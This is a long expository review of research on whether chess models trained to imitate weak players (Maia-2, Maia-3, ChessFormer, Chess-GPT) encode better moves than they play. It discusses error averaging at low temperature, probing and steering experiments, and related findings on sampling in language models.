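The two views lead to different predictions about a model trained only on weak play, such as a network trained on games from a single low rating band. Researchers could group threats by how much weak players' behavior changes when the threat is real, after accounting for simple cues like checks, and then test whether the network encodes each group.

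| How weak players respond to the threat | If a predictor can learn the mistakes alone | If predicting mistakes requires the better move |
|---|---|---|
| They sometimes see it and act on it | Encoded | Encoded |
| Their behavior barely changes | Encoded only in large models with plenty of data | Encoded in any accurate model |
| They never see it, and their behavior doesn't change | Absent at any size | Encoded in any accurate model |

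The last row is the clearest test. Finding that larger models know more would be weaker evidence, because larger models usually predict better, and on the rival view better predictors should also know more. The order in which models gain knowledge would be more informative. If predictors learn only what improves their predictions, larger models should first learn the threats that change behavior most.

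Such a test would have to avoid facts that are too simple. Hermann and Lampinen could read shapes, textures and colors from image networks well above chance before any training. After training, they could still read a single input with about 80% accuracy from networks whose task didn't require it. Finding that a network encodes an attack on a pawn would therefore prove little, and it would be more informative to find that it encodes the loss of a rook two moves later. The threats also shouldn't help predict anything else, such as the opponent's replies or the result, because the network could have encoded them for that purpose.

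Jiao and colleagues found that Maia-2 encodes threats about equally well at every rating setting. But Maia-2 learned from strong players as well as weak ones, so this finding doesn't test the last row.

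## The case that imitators beat their teachers by averaging out errors

On the third view, a model can play better than everyone it learned from as long as they make different mistakes, even if it has no hidden knowledge of better moves.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a story. Ben, who has never played chess, faces Shannon, a decent player rated 1400. The auditorium is full of 1000-rated players who want Ben to win, and on each of his turns they all shout a move. Ben plays whichever one is loudest. Players at that level blunder regularly, but it is rare for most of them to blunder on the same turn, so the loudest suggestion is usually sound. Ben plays better than anyone in the audience could alone, without help from a stronger player.

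An imitation model trained on these players learns what share of them would choose each move. Suppose 60% choose the right move in a position and the other 40% split evenly among four bad ones. A perfect imitation model picks the right move 60% of the time at temperature 1, 90% at 0.5, and 100% near 0. The right move only needs to be the most common choice. If 20% of the players choose it and the rest split evenly among twenty bad moves, each bad move gets 4%, and the model still picks the right one 100% of the time near temperature 0.

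Now suppose 60% of the players make the same wrong move and 40% find the right one. The model picks the right move 40% of the time at temperature 1, 31% at 0.5, and 0% near 0, because lowering the temperature makes the most common move more likely even when it's a mistake.

Real games contain both kinds of position. If four-fifths of positions are like the 60% example and one-fifth are like the trap, the model finds the right move 56% of the time at temperature 1 and 80% of the time near temperature 0. At the lower temperature it would look much stronger overall while still playing the wrong move in every trap position.

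### What the theorems require

Zhang and colleagues define *transcendence* as a model getting a higher average reward than its best demonstrator. The reward could be the chance of winning after a move. They assume that the model has unlimited data and can fit any function, and that each of its *k* demonstrators is equally likely to have supplied any given example. Under these assumptions, the model learns the plain average of the demonstrators' distributions.

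At temperature 1, such a model can't transcend. Its average reward *R* is the average of the demonstrators' rewards,

*R*(model) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(demonstrator *i*),

and an average can't be higher than its largest member.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats its best demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always playing the model's most likely move would beat that demonstrator. This is because the model's play approaches that policy as the temperature approaches 0, so its reward approaches the policy's reward. The condition applies to the average over all test positions, so a model can meet it while failing in some of them. In the mixed example, the model scores 80% near temperature 0, which would beat a group whose best player scores 75% but not one whose best player scores 85%.

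They give two cases that meet the condition. In one, a single demonstrator knows the best move but sometimes picks a legal move at random instead. Suppose there are 30 legal moves and the demonstrator picks at random nine times out of ten. The demonstrator then plays the best move 13% of the time and each other move 3% of the time, so a model that imitated it exactly would play perfectly when sampled near temperature 0.

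In the other case, each demonstrator plays perfectly in some positions and randomly in the rest. If ten such specialists divide the positions among them, the average is again 13% for the best move and 3% for each of the others. The model outperforms them all as long as the test includes positions from at least two specialties, because otherwise one specialist would already be perfect.

Both cases rely on random errors. A related effect is well known in statistics, where a simple formula fitted to an expert's past judgments can outperform the expert because it leaves out their random errors.

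The theorems also assume that the training data cover every position in the test. In chess, most positions after about move 15 are new, so the model has to work out how weak players would vote from what they did in similar positions. Zhang and colleagues plotted the activations of their model's last layer and found that they separated positions that were already decided from ones that were still open. Even on the averaging view, then, the network has to do more than tally votes. It has to represent which positions call for similar moves, but it doesn't have to represent a better move than the one weak players favor.

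### The chess experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained three ChessFormers on Lichess games from 2023, with rating caps of 1000, 1300 and 1500. They ran each one at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5 and rated it from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, which they had already measured at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 on Lichess. A ChessFormer lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

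| Rating cap in the training data | Rating at temperature 0.001 | Above the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450 to 1500 | Yes |
| 1300 | About 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | Similar to the players in the data | No |

ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theorems predict. Zhang and colleagues got the idea from Maia 1100, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 but plays at around 1500. Maia's developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, had offered the same explanation in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, where they compare a game against Maia 1100 to "playing a committee of 1100-rated players".

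To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish. For each of ChessFormer's moves, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and another 100 at temperature 0.75, and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three | In Stockfish's top five |
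|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 gains only about two percentage points per move on average, but more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that low temperature helps a lot in a few positions rather than a little in many. This makes sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders.

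Even at temperature 0.001, about 70% of the model's moves weren't Stockfish's first choice, though many were probably almost as good. The model could still improve a lot, but not by lowering the temperature further, because it is already playing its most likely move.

### Why the effect stopped at 1500

Zhang and colleagues think the games capped at 1500 weren't diverse enough. They sampled a million games from each dataset and, for each position with more than 100 recorded moves, measured how evenly the players' choices were spread over the legal moves. The scale runs from 0, where everyone plays the same move, to 1, where every legal move is equally common. The average score fell as the rating cap rose. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is something like a noisy 1500-rated player, but that a 1500-rated player isn't just a noisy 2000-rated one.

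There are only three datasets here, and the positions come mostly from openings and endings, since few others recur often enough. The diversity measure also ignores which move is most common, though diversity helps only when that move is the right one. In the example where 60% find the right move and four bad moves get 10% each, if the right move swapped shares with a bad one, the players would be exactly as diverse as before, but the model's score near temperature 0 would drop from 100% to 0%.

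Shared mistakes may therefore explain the failure better than low diversity does. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe a tempting but wrong pawn move that the Maia models predict people stop playing only at a rating of around 1500. If most weaker players choose it, a vote among them would choose it too.

Size alone probably didn't hold ChessFormer 1500 back. All three ChessFormers ended up near 1500, which could mean that a small network that can't see the board can't play any better, but *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against this. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the three ChessFormers, and of a model the same size that Karvonen had trained without a rating cap, on grandmasters' games. The copies of Karvonen's model played considerably better.

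Stronger demonstrators still seem to matter a great deal. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a model on games by players rated 1800 and above, then had it play 200 games against ChessFormer 1500, with both models always choosing their most likely legal move. The new model won 163, drew 30 and lost 7. But it was also about four times as large as ChessFormer 1500, so the difference doesn't come from the data alone.

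Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea outside chess. In a simulation, five labelers sorted examples into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the true rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best labeler when the labelers differed enough from one another and the temperature was low. Several language models also answered reading-comprehension questions better at lower temperatures, though this doesn't show that they outperformed the people who wrote their training text. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say it isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

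### Denoising, selection and generalization

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform the group of demonstrators it imitates. Averaging out their errors is *skill denoising*. In *skill selection*, the model relies on whichever demonstrators know a given subject. In *skill generalization*, it combines what different demonstrators know to answer a question that none of them could.

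They tested all three on a fictional world with about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. One fact might be that a certain character died in Galadron Abyss, and another might name that place's ruler. Simulated demonstrators wrote paragraphs about this world, and some of their beliefs were false. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on the paragraphs and had it complete the true facts. Because they had made up all the names, the model couldn't have learned the answers beforehand.

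In the denoising test, each demonstrator knew the same share of the facts and held an independent false belief about each of the rest. A model trained on 100 demonstrators who each knew only 20% of the facts was over 80% accurate at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single demonstrator.

The number of demonstrators matters because each one repeats the same false belief every time. With five demonstrators at 20% accuracy, on average one gives the right answer and the other four give four different wrong ones, so no answer stands out. With 100, about twenty agree on the right answer while the wrong answers scatter. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' single noisy player makes a new random error each time. The novice from the earlier examples, who nearly always pushes the pawn to g6, is more like one of Abreu and colleagues' demonstrators, and more games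 from that novice would never make the knight move the most common choice.

Selection can work even when non-experts share a misconception, provided that people write more about what they know. Suppose one writer knows chess openings and another knows endings. Each is right 90% of the time on their own subject and 10% on the other, so each averages 50% across the two. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a perfect imitation model is right

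0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

of the time at temperature 1. It beats both writers without any change to the sampling. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to supply any example. For two demonstrators *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can outperform both at temperature 1 only if the average of

(*a*'s reward − *b*'s reward) × (*a*'s share of the examples − *b*'s share)

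over the test questions is positive. In other words, the better demonstrator on a question has to be the one who tends to answer it. If both writers wrote equally about everything, this average would be zero and the model would score 50%.

In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how closely the demonstrators kept to the areas they knew. With enough demonstrators, the model was almost perfectly accurate even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, and it did better the more the demonstrators kept to what they knew. But the experiment seems to have generated each demonstrator's false beliefs separately, so it may not show how well selection works when many people share a misconception.

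Something similar may happen in chess. Players have to move even in positions they don't understand, but their earlier moves reveal something about their strength. A model that reads the whole game could predict better moves after a well-played opening, because stronger players are more likely to play the opening well.

Frisoni and colleagues combined five chess models, each fine-tuned on one grandmaster's games, and trained a router to choose two of them at each step of the computation. Against the weakest Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win, the combined model scored 15.0 percentage points higher than the model they had started from, while the best single-grandmaster model scored 11.5 points higher. The combined model also outperformed similar models whose parts had learned from random mixtures of the same games.

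### Answers that no demonstrator had

Of the three, only generalization requires the model to produce knowledge that no demonstrator had. In denoising and selection, at least some demonstrators already give the right answer.

To test generalization, Abreu and colleagues gave each demonstrator a single area of knowledge and no false beliefs. One demonstrator might know where a character died, and another who rules that place. The researchers asked the model who rules the place where the character died, a question neither demonstrator could answer. To teach the model this format, they trained it on 80,000 two-step facts whose parts both fell within one demonstrator's area.

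The model got 34% of the new questions right, compared with about 20% for always guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rephrasing the single facts in several ways raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns the problem back into selection, because the model then needs only two facts that individual demonstrators had taught it.

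They also explain that a model that prefers simple solutions should learn to combine facts once storing every two-step answer separately takes more entries than storing the single facts plus a rule for chaining them. Their training set had 80,000 two-step facts and 54,500 single ones, so chaining was already the simpler solution unless the rule takes a very large number of entries to store. The model still failed on about two-thirds of the new questions, which suggests that real training doesn't reliably find the simplest solution.

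Generalization is the closest of the three to the hidden knowledge in the first view. A chess model might learn from some players that a queen can attack two pieces at once, learn from others how to guard a rook, and combine the two to find a better move in a position where every demonstrator makes a mistake. But a good imitation model would still predict the mistake, because the better move would show up in its forecast only if it helped predict what the players do.

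### Telling averaging apart from hidden knowledge

If averaging explains a model's strength, the better action is already its most likely output, and a user can get it just by changing the sampling. Hidden knowledge would be knowledge of a better action that the model ranks below its most likely output.

This distinction is less clear for language models, because the most likely answer may not begin with the most likely word. Suppose a model starts an answer with one word 60% of the time, then splits evenly among six answers. The other 40% of the time, it starts with another word and always continues to the same answer. Choosing the most likely word at each step produces one of the 10% answers and misses the 40% one. *Power sampling* instead raises the probability of each whole answer to a power and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a power of 4, the probability of the 40% answer rises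 to about 98%.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that approximately sampling from a sharpened distribution made base models reason about as well as models trained with reinforcement learning, without any further training. But when Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained models to match the sharpened distribution directly, the gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. They suggest that the benefit comes simply from picking out answers to which the base model already assigns high probability.

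On harder problems, a model's most likely output is often not good enough. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model solved 10.0% per attempt and the trained version 19.3%. Power sampling was no better than always choosing the most likely token. They then had the base model write its answers, but inserted the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting the base model's first choice of token.

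Those tokens came from another model, so this doesn't show that the base model knew they were better. But Zhang, Lu and colleagues also found that forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. One word can't teach competition mathematics, so that part of the skill was already in the base model. Selection might explain the improvement, since the base model learned from many kinds of writers and this opening may make it predict more careful ones. The improvement can't come from averaging, because the base model didn't usually begin with "Alright".

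Averaging can't explain a model of weak players choosing better moves in positions where the players' most common choice is wrong. In the trap that catches 60% of players, no sampling temperature makes the right move the most likely one. If a small change inside a network made it the most likely, the model would have to be using something other than a vote among its demonstrators. Recovering good moves in positions where a chess model's most likely output is a blunder would be evidence of this. Theories of how strong models correct weaker models' labels also involve more than vote counting.

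Such a test needs positions that are common enough to show what the demonstrators usually do. The model's own predictions aren't a safe substitute, because the model may predict a blunder where most players would find the right move, and correcting it would then only make it match the majority. All the demonstrators also have to be weak, or the change inside the network might only switch the model from predicting weak players to predicting strong ones.

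## What a chess model encodes when it is set to play like a novice

A chess model that blunders at a low rating setting might not encode the information needed to find the better move, or it might encode that information without using it. Jiao and colleagues tried to find out which is true of Maia-2 by giving it the same positions at different ratings and probing its activations for facts about the board. The probes should be less accurate at low ratings if the model encodes less there, and equally accurate at every rating if it encodes the same information but uses it differently. In the second case, a limited change to the network might also lead it to play the better move.

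Their results favor the second explanation. But the way Maia-2 takes in the rating makes some of those results less surprising than they look.

### How the rating enters the network

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine separate Maia networks with a single one because their predictions were inconsistent across ratings. For example, Maia 1100 found a mate in one that Maia 1700 missed. The new network was trained on 169 million Lichess games. The probability it assigns to the correct move rises steadily with the rating in about 27% of test positions, compared with 1% for the original networks.

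Maia-2 processes a position in two stages. First, a board encoder of twelve convolutional blocks turns the position into eight grids of 64 numbers each. The encoder never receives the ratings. Then the network expands each grid into a token, a list of 1,024 numbers, and passes the eight tokens through two transformer blocks. Each block uses attention to share information between tokens. Every token produces a query, a key and a value, and the better one token's query matches another's key, the more of the other's value it takes in.

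This is where the ratings enter. Maia-2 has a learned list of 128 numbers for each of its eleven rating categories. It joins the list for the player to move, *e*ₐ, to the list for the opponent, *e*ₒ, multiplies the result by a learned matrix *W*, and adds it to the queries *Q*:

*Q′* = *Q* + (*e*ₐ ⊕ *e*ₒ)*W*.

Changing the rating therefore changes how much each token takes from the others. After the second block, the network averages the eight tokens into one list of 1,024 numbers. For every rating, the same output layer turns that list into a score for each move.

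In most positions, the rating setting doesn't affect the model's top choice. Tang and colleagues found that the predicted move changed at most 22% of the time when they varied the player's own rating, and at most 6% of the time when they varied the opponent's. Jiao and colleagues always gave both players the same rating.

### A million positions where the rating decides

Jiao and colleagues searched Lichess games for positions where Maia-2 predicts a worse move up to some rating and Stockfish's top move at every higher rating. They found 2.28 million and kept the 1.15 million in which the move predicted at the lowest setting lowers the player's winning probability by more than ten percentage points. The position with the early queen would qualify if Maia-2 predicted the pawn move to g6 at the lowest setting and the knight move at, say, 1400 and above.

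This selection gives the largest possible contrast, since Maia-2 is always wrong at the lowest setting and always right at the highest. But it excludes positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every rating, so the results apply only where the network can find the move at some rating. The selection also depends on Maia-2's predictions rather than on weak players' actual moves. Maia-2 predicts only about half of people's moves correctly, so in some of these positions most players rated below 1100 may have found the right move.

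A user can get the better move in any of these positions by raising the rating. The experiment measures how much of the knowledge behind that move the model still encodes when the rating is low.

### What the probes could read

The researchers wrote a program that answers 172 yes-or-no questions about a position. Of these, 128 are about whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, 64 for each side. The others include whether a king is in danger, whether a player can capture the queen, whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once, and whether a player still has both bishops. The program uses only the current position and doesn't look ahead.

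In 93.6% of the positions, at least one of these facts is relevant to the blunder, because it concerns something that Maia-2's move deals with at high ratings but not at low ones.

Jiao and colleagues trained a separate probe for every fact at each of the eleven rating settings and after each of the two transformer blocks, for a total of nearly 3,800. For each fact they used up to 10,000 positions, and the fact was true in half of them, so guessing would score 50%. On positions held back from training, the probes averaged 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. Their accuracy barely changed with rating, with a standard deviation across ratings of 0.57 percentage points, averaged over the facts. But the quality of Maia-2's moves on the same positions changed greatly across ratings.

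Probes could be equally accurate at every rating even if the network stored each fact in a different form at each one. To check, the researchers applied probes trained at one rating to activations from another. Average accuracy fell only slightly, to 95.6% after the first block and 95.4% after the second. Probes trained at the highest rating and applied to activations from the lowest lost the most accuracy, scoring 93.2% and 92.8%. Their error rate rose from around 4% to around 7%, so the rating does alter the stored information a little, but most of what a probe learns at the expert setting still applies at the novice setting.

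### Why some of the stability is built in

The first twelve of Maia-2's fourteen blocks form the board encoder, which runs before the rating enters the network. Its output for a given position is therefore the same at every rating. The other two are transformer blocks, which add their results to the tokens instead of replacing them, so information from the encoder reaches the end of the network unless a later block cancels it. If the encoder has computed that the e5 pawn is hanging, a probe should be able to detect that at any rating.

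Maia-2's training also rewards it for keeping some of these facts. Besides predicting the move and the result, the network was trained to list all the legal moves, using the same final 1,024 numbers. Legal moves don't depend on skill, so the network needs this information at every setting. Nine of the 172 facts are whether the player to move has a particular legal capture, and many of the facts about threats to individual squares are closely related to legal captures.

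Some of the probes may have been tested on an easier task than the names of the facts suggest. A piece on e5 can be under threat only if it is there, so a probe for that threat could score well by detecting only whether the player in question has a piece on e5. Suppose the player has a piece there in a fifth of the positions without a threat. Such a probe would be right in all the positions with a threat and in four-fifths of the others, an average of 90% across the two groups. Jiao and colleagues don't describe matching the two groups of positions to rule this out.

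They also don't report how well probes do on the board encoder alone or on an untrained network. Testing an untrained network can be informative. Karvonen's probes for what stood on each square scored about 75% on untrained language models, compared with more than 99% on trained ones. For Maia-2, a probe on the encoder would be even more useful, because it would show which facts the rating had a real chance to affect.

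The probes show that the transformer blocks preserve these facts at low ratings, when they could have erased them. This is a weaker result than finding that the model independently computes the same information at novice and expert settings.

The facts are also quite simple. In the position with the early queen, they include the threat to the e5 pawn but not the loss of the rook after the push to g6, which depends on moves not yet played. A player can know the pawn is threatened and still miss the danger to the rook. The program also counts attackers and defenders without considering what the pieces are worth. If a pawn attacks a defended queen, the program reports no threat, although losing a queen for a pawn would usually decide the game. Jiao and colleagues chose simple facts so that the labels would be certain, and they leave knowledge of longer plans for future work.

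### Recovering the better move

Facts that can be read from the model's activations may have no effect on its choice of move, so Jiao and colleagues also tried to get better moves out of the activations produced when the model is set to a low rating.

In one experiment, the researchers retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which contains about 1.9 million weights (8.2% of the total), and froze everything before it. They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 facts, using positions where the fact was true and the best move dealt with it but the blunder didn't. If the fact was a threat to the player's own piece, for example, the best move had to move or defend that piece. Each layer learned to give the best move at all eleven ratings. The researchers left out the other 101 facts because each had fewer than 500 suitable positions.

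In the other experiment, they steered the network. For each fact, they found the sparse autoencoder features whose activity best distinguished positions where the fact was true. They then multiplied the activity of between one and twenty of these features by a factor of 2 to 20 and wrote the result back into the second transformer block. For each fact and rating, they used the number of features and the factor that worked best on training positions. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

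| Rating setting | Unmodified | Random features | Features for the fact | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The percentages show how often the model chose the best move on new positions. The bottom group combines two rating settings, below 1100 and 1100 to 1199. Because of how the researchers selected the positions, the unmodified model is always wrong at the below-1100 setting. Its 14.4% therefore comes entirely from the 1100 to 1199 setting, where it must be right about 29% of the time.

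Both methods also made the remaining errors less serious. At the ratings where the unmodified model got a position wrong, 52.5% of its moves were blunders. Steering reduced that to 32.1% and the retrained layers to 8.0%, while random features reduced it only to 47.3%.

The retrained layers might have succeeded by fitting peculiarities of the low-rating activations. To test this, Jiao and colleagues trained another set of layers using only activations from the highest rating, then used them at the lower ones. These layers still chose the best move 80.0% of the time below 1200. The original layer already gets all these positions right at the highest rating, so this training could only make it more confident in moves it was already choosing. The extra confidence was apparently enough to outweigh the low rating's effect on the activations.

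The researchers conclude that each layer draws out knowledge of its own fact. On positions selected for other facts, a layer trained for one fact did worse on average than the unmodified model at every setting from 1200 up, which suggests that retraining didn't simply produce a stronger chess player.

### How much the researchers supplied

Jiao and colleagues argue that a linear layer can only reweight the numbers it receives, so the better moves must have been available in the low-rating activations. This is true in the sense that the activations contained enough information to pick out those moves. The retrained layer is in effect a probe for the best move. It works well, but the way the researchers chose its training positions may have made the task much easier.

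If the fact is that an enemy piece on e5 has too few defenders, a move deals with it by capturing the piece. The best move in every position used to train that layer is therefore a capture on e5. The layer could learn to favor captures on e5 regardless of the rest of the position, and would only have to determine which piece should capture. It would also do badly on positions selected for a threat to d4, because it would favor captures on the wrong square. The poor results on other facts therefore fit this shortcut as well as they fit the researchers' explanation.

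The shortcut wouldn't help as much with threats to the player's own pieces, since there are usually several ways to move or defend a piece. To measure how much the shortcut matters overall, one could check how often the best move is just capturing with the least valuable piece on the square in question, or train the same kind of output layer directly on the board encoder. Without such a comparison, it is hard to say how much of the rise from 14.4% to 82.8% reflects knowledge the model already had but wasn't using.

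Steering avoids part of this problem because the original output layer still chooses the move. It also multiplies feature activity, so it can strengthen only features that were already active at the low rating. The large gain over random features is good evidence that Maia-2 uses these facts when choosing moves, and that some of them have too little influence at low ratings.

The researchers also checked whether steering had added knowledge. They ran the original probes on the steered activations, and accuracy changed by an average of 0.86 percentage points. This is within their one-point equivalence margin, but is no smaller than the typical variation between ratings.

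In both experiments, however, someone had already worked out which fact mattered. A player faces many attacked, defended and pinned pieces and has to decide which of them to worry about. If a coach says the e5 pawn needs attention, a novice will often find the right move. The experiments showed that Maia-2 at low ratings can find a good move when given this kind of hint, whereas at the expert setting it finds one without a hint.

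This is compatible with the researchers' view that the rating changes how much each fact influences the move. They don't claim this is the only mechanism. But deciding what matters in a position is a large part of chess skill, and their probes don't test whether Maia-2 retains that ability at low ratings.

### Evaluations that do change with the rating

Tang and colleagues also ran probes when they introduced Maia-2, and got a more mixed result. They used 500,000 Lichess positions and took activations immediately after the board encoder and after the transformer blocks.

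Tang and colleagues' probes could detect whether the player had both bishops, and whether the player could capture the queen, about equally well at every rating. Jiao and colleagues' list includes both facts, so the two studies agree where they overlap. But Tang and colleagues also probed for Stockfish's overall evaluation of middlegame positions, which measures who is winning and by how much. After the transformer blocks, this was easier to read at high ratings than at low ones. The same was true of the part of Stockfish's evaluation that scores how well White's pieces are placed.

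Tang and colleagues also found that these evaluations were harder to read after the transformer blocks than before them. They suggest that the blocks may be adjusting for human players' imperfections. If so, the encoder computes a fairly good evaluation for players of every rating, and the transformer blocks then lose some of it, especially at low ratings.

Several explanations could reconcile this with the flat results in the newer study. An overall evaluation combines many facts, so small losses in each could add up. It is also a number, which can become noisier while a yes-or-no answer remains easy to read. Finally, it depends much more on what is likely to happen next than a count of attackers and defenders does.

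Maia-2's other task, predicting who will win, may also make Stockfish's evaluation harder to probe for at low ratings, though neither study tests this. The network makes that prediction from the same final activations, and the right prediction depends on who is playing. An extra pawn often wins the game between experts, but between novices the next blunder may matter more. A good forecast of a novice game should therefore follow Stockfish's evaluation less closely, so a probe for that evaluation would do worse even if the network hadn't missed anything in the position.

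For overall evaluation, the hypothesis that Maia-2 has less knowledge at low ratings seems partly right, at least at the end of the network. The encoder still contains the information, but the output layer has no direct access to the encoder. Neither set of probes tests for how good the position would be after each possible reply, which is closer to the better move than overall evaluation is. In the position with the early queen, that would mean testing whether the activations encode that Black is losing a rook after the pawn push and is fine after the knight move.

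### When the rating reaches every square

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2. Maia-3 treats each of the 64 squares as a token and attaches both players' ratings to every token before the first layer, so it has no encoder that works without the ratings. Its largest version predicts 57.1% of human moves on a test where Maia-2 predicts 52.0%, though part of that advantage may come from seeing the previous seven positions as well as the current one. If Jiao and colleagues' probes gave equally flat results on Maia-3, an encoder that doesn't see the ratings couldn't be the reason.

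There is already some evidence about how Maia-3's computation changes with the rating. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied a version with eight layers and 23 million weights. Each layer has sixteen attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention operation that can specialize in different things. Litman removed each head in turn, at every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. He then calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered,

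depth = Σ *l* × *m*(*l*) / Σ *m*(*l*),

where *m*(*l*) is the total change in the score from removing the heads in layer *l* one at a time. If heads in layer 2 account for a change of 3 and heads in layer 6 for a change of 1, the average depth is 3. If the contribution of layer 6 then grows to 3, the average depth becomes 4, even though layer 2 does exactly what it did before.

Litman found a similar pattern for forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once and so win the queen, as the rating rose. For knight forks, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers between ratings of 700 and 2500, rising at each of the eighteen steps. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it increased by 0.52 to 0.55 layers. In all these positions, the fork was the model's first choice at every rating, so the model was reaching the same move in a somewhat different way.

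Much of the shift comes from a few attention heads. One in layer 2 contributes about the same amount at every rating. Two in layers 5 and 7 contribute four to eight times as much to knight forks at high ratings as at low ones, and at a rating of 2500 they account for 30% of the total effect. The layer 5 head seems to link a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could attack both it and something else. When set to a low rating, Maia-3 therefore relies relatively more on an early, general computation and much less on later ones specific to knight moves.

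Litman considered whether this shift just reflected the model's growing confidence in good moves, but he found that blunders in the same positions also shifted deeper, by 0.2 to 0.3 layers, even as the model became less likely to choose them. In a separate check with the logit lens, the fork's score also came close to its final value later in the network when the rating was higher.

This makes it less likely that Maia-3 does the same work at every rating and differs only in its final choice. But removing a head measures only its effect on the output, which could shrink even if the head computes just as much. At 700, the heads in layers 5 and 7 might detect the same forks but influence the move less, or they might not detect them at all. Probing those heads at several ratings could show which is true. Litman also studied only attention heads, which leaves out the other half of each layer.

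### Turning up the skill in Chess-GPT

Maia-2 and Maia-3 receive a rating as an input. Karvonen's Chess-GPT models, trained in 2024, do not, but he showed that changing their activations could make them play better. He trained two language models, with 25 and 50 million weights, to predict the next character in the written move lists of 16 million Lichess games, so they had to work out the position from the moves. As evidence that they also learned to estimate the players' skill, he reported that a probe of the larger model could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network of the same size.

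Karvonen acknowledges in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* that the probe might have picked up something that only correlates with skill, so he tested whether the models used the information. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players and over 2,000 games between weak players, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one to get a *skill vector*, a list of 512 numbers for each layer. He multiplied this vector by a small constant and added it to the activations of several layers as the model played. Subtracting it instead should make the model play worse.

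Each version played 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated around 1300. Draws counted as half a win.

| Model and starting position | Unmodified | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller model, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger model, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
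| Smaller model, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

From the normal starting position, adding the vector helped only a little. Karvonen reports the best of several settings he tried, so a gain of two or three points could be partly luck. He suggests there was little room for improvement because the average rating in the training data was 1690, higher than the models' own level. A model already trained to predict players better than itself won't gain much from being steered towards stronger play.

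When games started with twenty random moves, which produce positions that hardly ever come up in real games, the larger model's score fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Karvonen's explanation was that someone who opens with twenty senseless moves is probably a terrible player, so a good predictor should expect more bad moves. The model might instead have only memorized familiar patterns, but the skill probe supports Karvonen's explanation, since it classified 99.4% of 4,000 randomly started games as the work of weak players. Adding the skill vector then raised the larger model's score to 43.2%.

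The skill vector can't have supplied the knowledge of how to play in these strange positions, because it is the same few thousand numbers at every move of every game and contains nothing about the position on the board. The stronger play was therefore recoverable from the model. The experiment also improves on the work with Maia-2, because a general push towards skilled play was enough for Chess-GPT to find better moves without any information about which threat to look at.

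The vector restored about half of the performance the model lost when games started from random moves. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen says it's hard to know whether it failed to restore the rest because the model copes poorly with unfamiliar positions or because his method is crude. If the constant is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes random characters. Half may also be an underestimate, because random moves sometimes leave one side with a winning position. This would pull the results towards 50% however well the model played, so it might score below 69.6% even at full strength.

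The drop in performance when Karvonen subtracted the vector is less informative, because there are many ways to make a chess model play badly. He did require that more than 98% of the model's moves remain legal, so the subtraction hadn't simply broken the model.

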